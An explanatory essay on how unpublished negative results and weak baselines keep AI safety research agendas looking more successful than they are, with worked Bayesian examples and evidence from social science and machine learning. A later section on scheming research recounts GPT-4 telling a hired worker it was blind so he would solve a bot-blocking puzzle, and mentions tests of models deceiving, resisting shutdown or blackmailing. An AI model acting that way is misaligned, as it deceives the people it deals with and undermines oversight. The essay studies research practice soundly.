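# Unpublished Negative Results in AI Safety Research and How They Keep Weak Research Agendas Alive

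## What the file drawer is, and how often failed studies disappear

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is experimental. Researchers try out methods for understanding, training and supervising AI models, and many of those methods fail. Once a team has a result, someone writes it up or the team moves on to something else. Funders, managers and newcomers then rely partly on the written work when they decide where to assign money and staff or what to work on. If failed projects go unwritten more often than successful ones, the written record makes the research look more successful than it is. A line of work can then keep attracting support after most of the attempts within it have failed.

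The *file drawer* is the usual name for completed or abandoned studies whose results are never made public, usually because the studies failed. *Publication bias* is the tendency for a study's result to affect whether it is published, and this tendency distorts the public record. Studies also go unpublished for unrelated reasons, as when a student graduates or a company reorganises a team, but if studies were lost only at random, the loss would waste effort without misleading anyone much.

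A *negative result* is a finding that a method did not work, or did no better than a simpler alternative. A *null result* is the statistical case, where a test detected no effect. Most of the measurements below concern null results, but most failures in AI safety are negative results in the broader sense. Typically, a team trains a model with a new technique, compares scores and sees no improvement. Some failures teach more than others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) separates flawed methods from sound experiments that found nothing, and allows for cases where nobody can tell which happened. A large clinical trial that finds no effect is strong evidence about the drug, but Lee points out that a preliminary computational experiment may fail to converge only because of an implementation choice. Much failed safety work is probably more like the computational experiment,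 which makes it less informative and easier to forget.

A *research agenda* is a connected set of problems and methods that a group pursues over years toward a larger goal, such as understanding a model's internal workings well enough to check whether it is deceiving its users. No single experiment refutes an agenda. To judge one fairly, an outsider would want to know its *attempt count*, the number of projects begun within it, reported or not. Ten published successes are stronger evidence for an agenda if the group tried twelve projects than if it tried a hundred. Occasionally a team publishes a *deprioritization statement*, which explains why it is reducing or ending work on an agenda. These statements provide much of the direct evidence about failure in AI safety.

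Some of that evidence concerns *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each step, called its internal activations. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those activations as a few active features, drawn from a very large stock, from which the original numbers can be rebuilt. Researchers hope that people will be able to interpret the features. For example, one might stand for mentions of a city and another for flattery.

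A *linear probe* is a much simpler tool. It is a classifier, essentially a weighted sum of the activations, that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property they chose in advance. A *baseline* is the simpler or older method against which they compare a new one, and a linear probe is a natural baseline for an SAE. For example, if an SAE identifies harmful requests correctly nine times in ten, it still does worse than a probe that is right nineteen times in twenty on the same data. Identifying harmful requests is a *downstream task* in this example, meaning a task worth doing for its own sake that researchers use to test whether a method is useful.

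### Why safety research leans on reported progress

New drugs and batteries can be tested directly, but few AI safety agendas have a final test to pass, because many aim at systems that do not exist yet. Their methods are meant for supervising models more capable than the supervisors, or for catching deception by a model good enough to hide it. Researchers can try these methods on present models and artificial stand-ins, and some of the resulting tools are useful now.

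Funders and newcomers therefore rely on intermediate signs, such as papers, demonstrations, benchmark gains and the researchers' confidence. Outsiders see nearly all of these only because somebody chose to report them. The same rate of unreported failures should do more damage in such a field than in one where a decisive trial is coming anyway. This argument rests on the field's structure, and nobody has measured the effect.

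AI safety researchers post papers on arXiv, an open server that does not require peer review, and submit many of them to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They also write for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and the large AI laboratories publish on their own blogs. Only the conferences routinely use referees who might reject a paper for a dull result, and a researcher could describe a failed experiment in a blog post the same day. The best evidence from social science still gives reason to doubt that the file drawer is small, because most of the null results there never reached an editor.

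### Rosenthal's problem

In the classic statement of the problem, *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal (1979) wrote that in any research area "one cannot tell how many studies have been conducted but never reported". In what he called the extreme view, journals contain the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, and laboratory file drawers contain the 95 percent that found nothing.

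The 5 percent comes from the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which lets through about one in twenty tests of an effect that does not exist. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, $P$ the power of the studies (the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there) and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, normally 0.05. The share of studies with a positive result is then

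$$\pi P + (1-\pi)\alpha.$$

Rosenthal's extreme view is the case $\pi = 0$, where every positive result is an error. Many positive results can be false even in a milder case. If one idea in five is right, studies catch real effects half the time, and 5 percent of studies of wrong ideas come out positive, then 14 percent of all studies come out positive. Two in seven of those positive results are false, but someone who reads only the positive papers sees nothing but successes.

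Rosenthal could not count the hidden studies, but he could ask how many there would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In its standard form the calculation takes $k$ published studies, each with a score $Z$ expressing how far its result lies from chance, and combines them as $\sum Z/\sqrt{k}$. Adding $X$ filed studies that average out to zero leaves the sum alone and raises the divisor to $\sqrt{k+X}$. The combined result falls to the edge of significance (a score of 1.645 in a one-sided test) when

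$$X = \frac{(\sum Z)^2}{2.706} - k.$$

Ten studies with a score of 2 each could withstand about 138 unpublished null results, whereas two such studies could withstand only about four. This calculation is useful for deciding when to worry, but it doesn't estimate how many null results actually went unpublished. It also requires comparable scores across studies, which safety papers seldom provide.

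### A case where every study is known

Measuring the file drawer directly requires a list of studies that includes those never written up as papers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS). This programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. A typical experiment randomly varies the picture or question wording that respondents see. Researchers compete for places, referees review their proposals, and samples must be large enough to detect the expected effect. A null result from TESS is therefore unlikely to come from a careless or tiny study.

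The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for a manuscript from each one, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none to ask what had happened. They excluded seven studies that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose result or fate they could not establish. They sorted the remaining 221 by the researchers' own interpretation of their findings: strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they failed to support all or most, and mixed otherwise.

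| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Franco and colleagues found that strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. The gap in write-up rates remained after they controlled for the researchers' publication records, their discipline and the year of the study. Strong results outnumbered null ones by less than two to one among the studies researchers ran, but by nearly six to one among those published.

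Most of the missing null results were never written up. Of the 17 null studies that were, 10 (59 percent) were published, compared with 64 percent of the written-up studies with strong results. Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication among written-up studies. The sample is small, and researchers may have written up only their most interesting null results, so the comparison does not rule out editorial bias. Still, the findings show that a field can lose most of its null results without an editor rejecting them.

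Why did the authors not write? Franco and colleagues had 26 detailed replies from researchers who had obtained null results and produced no paper. Fifteen said that they had dropped the project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, in some cases although they found it interesting themselves. Nine had given the write-up a lower priority and turned to other work. The last two are the most troubling. Their TESS experiments had not worked out, and they went on to publish papers supporting the original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples, that is, from whichever respondents were easy to reach. In those cases the literature gained a positive result on weaker evidence and never received the negative result on stronger evidence. (Safety researchers have further reasons for silence, some of them peculiar to the field.)

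The figure of 65 percent may be out of date even for its own population. For the working paper *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. The responses covered 107 funded studies. Researchers had not written up 28 percent of those without a significant main result, compared with 8 percent of those with one. Editors again made little difference, since journals had accepted about four in five of the submitted papers in either group. The findings appeared in a journal two years later as *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), which concludes that the tendency to leave insignificant results unwritten persists but is substantially smaller than in the decade before.

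The size of the decline is hard to estimate because the two surveys classified results differently. Moniz and colleagues had no mixed category and asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance. It had not in 43 percent of the funded studies, about twice the share that the earlier survey classed as null, so their null group probably includes some studies that the earlier survey would have called mixed. Reclassifying enough of the earlier survey's mixed studies as null to match the 43 percent share would lower its figure of 65 percent to roughly 39. This rough calculation assumes that the reclassified studies were typical of the mixed ones, and it still leaves a decline, though a smaller one.

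Moniz and colleagues also followed applicants who ran their experiments after TESS turned them down, mostly with much cheaper samples. These researchers left 41 percent of their non-significant results unwritten, compared with 28 percent among funded projects. The difference could be chance, and the rejected proposals may have been weaker. But it fits a suggestion by Franco and colleagues that people try harder to publish data that cost them a lot to obtain. If so, more non-significant results should go unpublished in fields with many quick, cheap experiments, which include plenty of those on small AI models.

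The share of negative results that go unpublished varies between fields, so there is no general rate to apply to AI safety. For antidepressants, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites research in which 98 percent of positive trials were published but only 48 percent of negative ones. By contrast, *Characterizing the File Drawer*, a meta-analysis of programmes that work through schoolchildren's parents, traced studies that were never written up through trial registries, funders' records and research laboratories. It found that researchers wrote up insignificant results at high rates for test scores, where its data were best. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, accept that the severity of the problem varies between disciplines and kinds of study, and note the researcher Daniele Fanelli's warning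 against treating it as universal when many fields lack evidence.

### Registered reports

*Registered reports* also show the effect of selection, because they remove it. In this format, authors submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect data. If the referees approve the question and design, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors keep to the plan. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

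In *An excess of positive results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared standard psychology papers with registered reports. Lee reports that 96 percent of results were positive in the 152 standard papers, against 44 percent in the 71 registered reports. An earlier count, which Scheel presented at a conference as *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), shows how the comparison worked. She took the first hypothesis in each paper and recorded whether the paper reported full or partial support for it. That count covered slightly fewer papers and found 96 percent against 43.

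The 96 percent is suspicious even without a comparison. In the formula above, the share of positive results cannot exceed the power of the studies (as long as power is above 5 percent). For honest single tests to succeed 96 percent of the time, almost every hypothesis in psychology would have to be true and almost every study would have to be powerful enough to confirm it. But psychology is notorious for low power, which Scheel observes is at odds with the 96 percent rate, so something other than researchers picking true hypotheses must be raising it.

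The 52-point gap is not a clean measure of publication bias, because the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. In Scheel's earlier count, 42 of the 68 registered reports repeated previous work, which researchers often have good reason to do when they doubt the original finding. None of the standard papers did. Among the 26 registered reports on new questions, the positive rate was higher, at 54 percent. That is still far below 96 percent, so replications account for only part of the difference, though 26 papers is a small sample. Researchers with a risky idea also have a reason to prefer registered reports, because the format guarantees publication. In addition, the standard papers came from a search for a phrase about testing a hypothesis, while the registered reports came from a curated list.

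The file drawer explains only part of the remaining gap. A researcher can also rerun an analysis until something turns out significant, or invent the hypothesis after seeing the data. Both habits produce positive papers without leaving any study unpublished, and registered reports restrain both. Comparing registered reports with other papers therefore shows how different a literature can look when authors commit themselves in advance, but not how much of the difference is due to each cause.

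### What AI safety lacks

Franco and colleagues could compute a publication rate because TESS kept a list of the studies it had run. Like TESS, clinical trial registries and journals that use registered reports record each study before its result can influence whether anyone reports it.

AI safety has no comparable list. Laboratories do not announce most of the projects they start, and the Alignment Forum contains only the posts people chose to write. Funders' grant records come closest, but a single grant can cover dozens of experiments, and research inside an AI company often has no outside funder. Even someone with full access to a laboratory's files would have to decide what counts as an attempt, since a six-month project may consist of several hundred training runs, most of which nobody expected to report. For the count to be usable, that rule would have to be set before the results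 came in.

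## How missing failures make an agenda look better to outsiders

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an outsider can lose by not knowing how many projects a group attempted. Suppose projects succeed half the time in a sound research agenda and 20 percent of the time in an unsound one, since even a poor idea occasionally produces a good score. A grant-maker who knows nothing else about an agenda gives it a 50 percent chance of being sound. The group pursuing it then completes ten projects, of which three succeed and seven fail. The example assumes that the projects are independent and that everyone agrees on which ones succeeded.

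The grant-maker should weigh each result by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the result would be if the agenda were sound, divided by how probable it would be if the agenda were unsound. For a success the ratio is 0.5/0.2, so each success multiplies the odds that the agenda is sound by 2.5. For a failure it is 0.5/0.8, so each failure multiplies them by 0.625. The ten results together give

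$$2.5^3 \times 0.625^7 \approx 0.58.$$

The full record of three successes in ten lowers the odds that the agenda is sound from even to 0.58 to one, a probability of 37 percent. This is mild evidence against the agenda, because three successes is closer to the two expected from an unsound agenda than to the five expected from a sound one.

Now suppose that the group publishes all three successes but only one of the seven failures. A grant-maker who takes these four papers at face value calculates $2.5^3 \times 0.625 \approx 9.8$ and concludes that the agenda is 91 percent likely to be sound. All four papers may be accurate and carefully done, and the error comes entirely from the six failures that nobody wrote up.

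A better-informed reader might know that a failure in this field has a one in seven chance of publication. For every seven successes, a sound agenda produces seven failures, one of which appears in print, so successes make up seven in eight of its published results. An unsound agenda produces 28 failures for every seven successes. Four of those appear, and successes make up seven in eleven. This reader therefore expects mostly good news from either kind of agenda and finds three successes and one failure unremarkable:

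$$\left(\frac{7/8}{7/11}\right)^3 \times \frac{1/8}{4/11} \approx 0.89.$$

The chance that the agenda is sound comes out at 47 percent, close to where it began.

Another reader might know nothing about publication rates but know that the group finished ten projects. Since the group publishes all its successes, the six unpublished projects must have failed. This reader can reconstruct the full record and arrives at 37 percent.

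| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agenda is sound |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 0.58 | 37% |
| The four published results, taken at face value | 9.8 | 91% |
| The four published results and the publication rate for failures | 0.89 | 47% |
| The four published results and the number of finished projects | 0.58 | 37% |

Knowing the number of attempts can therefore correct much of the distortion, even if nobody writes up the failures. The correction is perfect here only because every unpublished project failed. A project may instead be unpublished because it is still running, or because it succeeded but its author left before writing it up. If one success in ten went unpublished, a reader who knew about the ten finished projects and both publication rates would arrive at 49 percent instead of 37. An attempt count also doesn't show which ideas failed, so it can't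 stop other people from trying them again.

Unpublished failures also waste researchers' time, because later teams repeat them. If teams try an idea that does not work, one after another, and each failure has a one in seven chance of being published, an average of seven teams will have tried it by the time one failure is public. At three months per attempt, that is 21 months of work, 18 of which the later teams could have saved if the first had published. There is also a 34 percent chance that none of the first seven failures is published. Nobody knows the publication rate for failures in AI safety, but in the archive of survey experiments that Franco and colleagues studied, about one null result in five was published. At that rate, the average would be five attempts.

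### When more research makes the error worse

Outsiders may not correct their mistake as more papers come out. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of scientific publishing in which this correction often fails to happen. In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim that is either true or false. An experiment supports a true claim with probability $1-\beta$ (its power) and a false one with probability $\alpha$ (the false-alarm rate). A positive result is then published with probability $\rho_1$ and a negative one with the usually lower probability $\rho_0$. Readers see only the published results but update their belief as though every result were published. The process repeats until belief rises far enough for the community to treat the claim as established (which the paper calls canonization)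 or falls far enough for the community to reject it.

The worked example above is a short run of this process, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho_0 = 1/7$. What happens over a long run depends mainly on the direction in which the average published result pushes belief. With $\rho_1$ set to 1, results from a false claim push belief upward on average whenever

$$\alpha \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} > \rho_0\,(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

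The left side is how much mistaken positive results raise readers' confidence in the agenda, and the right side is how much correct negative results lower it. The right side shrinks in proportion to the chance that negative results are published. In the worked example, the two sides balance when that chance is about 49 percent. Below that, readers who take the published record at face value grow more confident in an unsound agenda, on average, with each new paper. When the chance is one in seven, the typical paper multiplies their odds that the agenda is sound by about 1.5, so they would be misled faster in a field that publishes more.

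Nissen and colleagues report a lower threshold for a more conventional setting. With a 5 percent false positive rate, a 40 percent false negative rate and readers who demand 99.9 percent confidence, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20 percent as likely to be published as positive ones. The threshold is lower because a false claim seldom passes a test in this setting. It rises with both error rates, so a field could not simply adopt 20 percent as a target. Small machine learning experiments may well have higher error rates, though that is a guess.

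In the model, requiring more evidence before accepting a claim gave no protection when few negative results were published, and it sometimes made matters worse when tests of a false claim came out positive a quarter of the time. When more evidence is required, lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out, so the outcome depends on the average effect of published results on belief. If that average favors the wrong answer, requiring more evidence only makes the wrong answer more certain.

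In the model, selective publication rarely led readers to reject a true claim. The main danger is therefore that outsiders keep believing in dead ends, not that they abandon good agendas. A funder with a fixed budget may still underfund a good agenda to pay for a bad one, but the model follows one claim at a time and doesn't include competition for money.

Nissen and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which negative results become easier to publish as belief in the claim grows, reasoning that a result is news if it contradicts what everybody thinks. False claims then became accepted as facts much less often. If the same holds in AI safety, outsiders are worst informed about agendas that are new or only moderately popular, because failures there surprise nobody.

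Several of the model's assumptions fit research agendas poorly. Its readers know the error rates exactly and are wrong only about publication, whereas no grant-maker knows how often an unsound safety agenda would produce a success. The model also assumes that research continues until the community has made up its mind, although Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that people lose interest and leave claims unresolved. Finally, the model tests a fixed claim, but an agenda can change in response to a failure. When an SAE performs badly, its defenders can reasonably reply that a better SAE might perform well, so a failed project may lower the odds that the agenda is sound by less than it would for a fixed claim. The model is more useful for explaining how a growing literature can mislead people than for its exact thresholds.

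### Failures that appear as successes

Some failures are published as successes. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials that included 24 negative studies, of which three were published as negative and five as positive. In machine learning, choosing a weak baseline is an easy way to produce the same effect. A new method that is slower or less accurate than the best existing one can still beat a poor one, and an outsider who reads "outperforms standard methods" has little chance of noticing that the baseline was weak.

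McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common this is in one area of computational physics. Scientists describe moving fluids with partial differential equations, which conventional software can solve more accurately the longer it runs. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. The subject is far from AI safety, but it allows a check that safety research seldom does, because anyone with the right expertise can run a better conventional solver and see whether the neural network still outperforms it.

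McGreivy and Hakim searched for papers by listing the researchers they knew in the area and checking the titles of everything each had published since 2016. They then looked at all the papers citing either of two prominent articles, followed up references, and added co-authors from relevant papers to their list. By April 2023 they had 358 candidates. They kept the 82 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for it, with that of a standard method. They concede that the search began informally and may have missed less-cited papers.

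Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or varied performance. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 made a fair comparison, which required meeting two rules. The methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, since any solver can be made faster by making it less accurate, and the conventional method had to be an efficient one for that equation. Sixty of the 76 papers (79 percent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed.

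Deciding which conventional methods count as efficient takes judgement, and here two specialists made the decision. They tested it by using stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, concentrating on highly cited work and simpler problems. The conventional solver won in seven of the ten cases, including one where a reported thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. Machine learning kept an advantage in the other three, usually a much smaller one than the paper had claimed.

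McGreivy and Hakim also looked for evidence that authors leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. They then compared the 76 papers that reported beating conventional solvers with 60 randomly chosen papers on physics-informed neural networks, a technique whose users generally know it to be slower than conventional solvers on such problems. In the first group, 80 percent of abstracts compared speed or computing requirements with those of conventional solvers, compared with 8 percent in the second. Only 12 percent of the papers in the second group made the comparison anywhere in the text.

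The gap between 80 and 8 percent probably exaggerates the bias. A paper could enter the winning group only if it compared speeds, while the 60 papers on the slower technique did not have to. Some of those researchers may also have cared about something other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Still, only seven of the 60 papers would have shown a reader how slow the technique was.

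Reporting the number of attempts does not correct for weak baselines. If one of the three successes in the worked example only looked like a success because its baseline was weak, the true record would be two successes and eight failures, and the chance that the agenda was sound would fall from 37 percent to 13 percent. A reader who knew that the group had finished ten projects would still calculate 37 percent. Nissen and colleagues found something similar when they set the real false positive rate at 25 percent and the rate that readers assumed at 5 percent. Some false claims then became accepted as facts even when every negative result was published.

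### What an outsider can find in AI safety

No study of AI safety has checked baselines on this scale. What exists is a few remarks by researchers about their own areas.

The clearest concerns SAEs. In early 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, noted that there were "surprisingly few negative results" showing that SAEs fail to help on downstream tasks. They knew of two. In one, SAE features were worse than a model's individual neurons at separating kinds of geographic information. In the other, an SAE-based method for removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model was less effective than existing methods. (Kantamneni and colleagues were about to add a third negative result, on probing.)

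Kantamneni and colleagues found that positive results were scarce too, which weakens the case that the shortage of published failures reflects unpublished negative results. They listed three cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. Most of the large literature on SAEs had instead measured progress by proxies, such as how accurately an SAE could rebuild the original activations. Heavy suppression of failures would have produced a more lopsided record than three published successes and two published failures. Many teams may have tried SAEs on practical tasks, failed and said nothing, or few may have tried. An outsider reading the papers in early 2025 could not have told whether to stop funding the method because many teams had failed or to pay for the tests because few had tried.

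Published results can also appear where few people notice them. In a 2025 online discussion of negative results on SAEs, one participant recalled a comparison of simple probing methods that he and others had made in 2023. They found that linear probes classified text well but often relied on accidental patterns in the data, and that the directions the probes found did not work for changing a model's behaviour. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for one class of examples from the average for another, did well at both classification and changing behaviour. These findings appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and he thought in hindsight that they should have had more attention. People who took up SAEs over the next two years could easily have missed this information about the baselines SAEs would have to beat. It was not a hidden failure of the SAE agenda, because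 his group had not tested SAEs, which were only just coming into use.

Outsiders can get an overview of the field's agendas from an annual catalogue, whose 2025 edition links to about 800 papers, posts and other items, up from about 300 the year before. The catalogue is meant to track work that did not succeed, and it has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. But an agenda can become inactive because its method failed, its funding ended or the only person working on it found another job. The catalogue sorts agendas by whether anyone is working on them and does not count how many of the inactive ones have a public explanation. Without a statement explaining why an agenda was deprioritized, a newcomer who finds it in the graveyard can see that people stopped working on it but has to guess why.

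A newcomer can learn even less from an agenda's absence from the catalogue. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* omitted a researcher whose agenda had appeared in the 2023 edition. He pointed out in the comments that he was still working and had just published his plans for the following year, and the editors restored a section on his agenda. The 2025 edition says that its editors spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly captured work that people can write papers about. One group complained that its 2025 entry gave invented titles for three of its outputs.

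Even a flawless catalogue of this kind would count only outputs, so it wouldn't show how many projects were attempted. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, but those might have come from 50 projects or from 300.

### What insiders hear, and who does not hear it

AI safety is a small field, and telling a colleague over lunch that an experiment did not work takes far less effort than writing a paper. A researcher inside the field might therefore reply, with some justification, that unpublished failures don't matter much, since people who work on SAEs talk to one another and know what has failed. In the same 2025 discussion of SAEs, an interpretability researcher admitted that his views on which applications looked promising had largely stayed in document comments and Slack messages, and that he should probably write more in public.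 Researchers clearly do share such views privately, at least with people who have access to the documents.

Hearing about unpublished failures in conversation helps more when the account is more complete. In the worked example, a reader who hears about all six is back at 37 percent. Among readers who otherwise take the record at face value, one who hears about five is at 48 percent, and one who hears about three is still at 70 percent. Three colleagues may also describe the same failed project, and the listener may count it as three. A remark that something "didn't really work" seldom includes the details that would show whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug.

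Careful readers can allow for missing failures, but their accuracy depends on knowing the publication rate. The reader in the example who knew it got within ten points of the right answer, while real readers of safety research have to guess it. If the true rate is one in seven, a reader who guesses one in two will conclude from the same four papers that the agenda has an 80 percent chance of being sound. A reader who guesses one in twenty will put the chance at 30 percent. Two sensible funders could therefore read identical papers and disagree about whether to renew a grant because they guessed different rates.

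Suspecting every group is also unfair to those that report everything. Suppose a second group runs only four projects and publishes all of them, three successes and one failure. Its evidence supports a 91 percent chance that its agenda is sound. A reader who applies the one in seven discount to every group will put that chance at 47 percent, the same as for the group that left six failures unwritten. The second group gains nothing from its openness unless it can show how many projects it ran.

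Both replies work best for people who are already well connected. A student choosing a first project has few colleagues to ask and little experience for estimating a publication rate, yet may commit several years based on published work. Researchers in other disciplines, or far from the few cities where most safety groups are, are in much the same position. Grant-makers can ask around, but the people who know an agenda best are often applying for money to continue it.

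Policymakers are even further removed from the research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and that this leaves people working on governance with a limited view of what current systems and methods cannot do. They warn that policymakers who rely on the positive results may write ineffective rules. The paper does not measure how many negative results go unpublished in AI or identify any policy that went wrong as a consequence. Its main example of research misleading governments comes from economics, where a 2010 paper on public debt and growth influenced austerity policies and was later found to contain calculation errors. That case shows how widely a flawed finding can spread among people who cannot check it, but it did not involve unpublished results.

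### When the missing result is a model that behaved well

Much safety research tests whether AI models will deceive their users, resist being shut down or blackmail someone when given the chance, rather than proposing a safety method. Misbehaviour attracts attention in this work, and the result most likely to go unreported is that the model behaved well. Leaving out those results makes models look more dangerous than they are, just as leaving out a safety method's failures makes the method look more useful than it is. In both cases, the agenda seems to outsiders to be producing more than it is.

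*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not want. Summerfield and eleven co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, point out that much of the public discussion relied on striking examples. In the best-known example, GPT-4 was being tested when it told a hired worker that it was a blind person so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested using the hiring service and operated the web browser for the model. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers accompany such examples with figures on how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

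A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has about a 95 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 300 runs. A researcher who runs the test 300 times and publishes only the most alarming transcript has shown that the behaviour can occur, but readers learn nothing about the other 299 runs. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that most of the papers do include rates. But a rate covers only the scenarios the researchers kept. If a team writes twenty scenarios and the model behaves well in nineteen, the team can publish a paper on the remaining one and accurately report that the model misbehaved in 40 percent of runs. An outsider would also need to know about the other nineteen scenarios to interpret that figure.

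There is still a good argument for publishing the alarming case, because knowing that a potentially catastrophic behaviour is possible is valuable even before anyone knows how common it is, just as one engine failure is worth reporting without a full survey of engines. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases can reveal risks. They object that a case nobody can repeat might be an accident of one prompt, and that caveats in the original paper tend to disappear once other people cite it. They do not claim that scheming is unreal or unlikely in future models. They also did not count how many tests in which models behaved well went unreported, so their paper gives reasons to expect unpublished negative results in this area but does not show how many there are.

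The history of ape-language research shows how a complete record can expose weak results. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes sign language and reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The researchers wrote down the most impressive moments but did not estimate how often such combinations would arise by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University who had begun as an enthusiast, set out to document every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and funders withdrew from ape-language research.

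## How a team misjudges its own agenda

A research team can judge its own agenda less accurately than an outsider, even though it has seen all its failures, if it decides that those failures don't count, perhaps because the code had a bug or the data were poor. Nim's trainers were likewise present for every sign he made and did not notice that they were prompting him. In the worked example, a team that weighed all seven failures along with the three successes would put the chance that its agenda is sound at 37 percent. If it excused all seven failures, it would put the chance at 94 percent, which is higher than the 91 percent reached by the outsider who took the four published papers at face value.

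### What a failed experiment tests

No experiment tests an idea alone. To test a new way of detecting deception, for example, a team has to write code, collect examples of honest and deceptive text, and choose a task on which to measure success. The attribution problem is that a poor score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies with the idea, the code, the data or the task.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes why a failed search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a feature that tracks some grammatical distinction and finds none. The researcher may have looked in the wrong part of the model, or the SAE's design may rule out the right kind of feature. Its training data may have contained too few examples of the distinction, or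 the step that computes the features may be inaccurate. In any of these cases, the model could still represent the distinction.

One failure is rarely strong evidence against an agenda, because projects can also fail for technical reasons. Suppose the success rates in the worked example, 50 percent for a sound agenda and 20 percent for an unsound one, apply to projects without technical faults, and that another 40 percent of all projects have a fault that makes them fail however good the idea is. Projects then fail 70 percent of the time under a sound agenda and 88 percent under an unsound one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the agenda is sound by about 0.8. One failure lowers the probability that the agenda is sound from 50 percent to 44 percent. Five in a row lower it to 24 percent, and ten lower it to 9 percent.

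This assumes that faults strike each project separately. If all ten projects ran on the same code, and that code had a 40 percent chance of being broken, the ten failures together would multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 0.86.$$

Ten straight failures would mostly be evidence that the code was broken, so the chance that the agenda is sound would still be 46 percent. A run of failures is strong evidence against an agenda only if the attempts differed in their code, data and tasks. Even then, the cause can be unclear. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, has remained unsure why its own research programme failed.

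### How failures drop out of a team's judgement

Some of the best evidence on how scientists first explain unwelcome results comes from molecular biology. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded weekly meetings at leading American laboratories, where researchers presented their latest data. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) covers 12 of these meetings, from three laboratories. Of the 417 results counted, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists initially blamed the method for 196 of these (88 percent), suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

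The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected findings, and 84 of them recurred. They now gave theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 and blamed the method for only 33. These counts, from three laboratories, contradict a popular account in Wilson Quarterly, *Better Science Through Failure*, in which Dunbar's researchers almost always blamed mistakes even when an anomaly kept appearing. Blaming the method was also a sensible first guess. The scientists told interviewers that they knew experimental errors were common, and 70 of the 154 findings they followed up did not recur, although some of the follow-ups used modified methods. The 69 unexpected findings that nobody followed up are more worrying, because the first explanations for them went untested.

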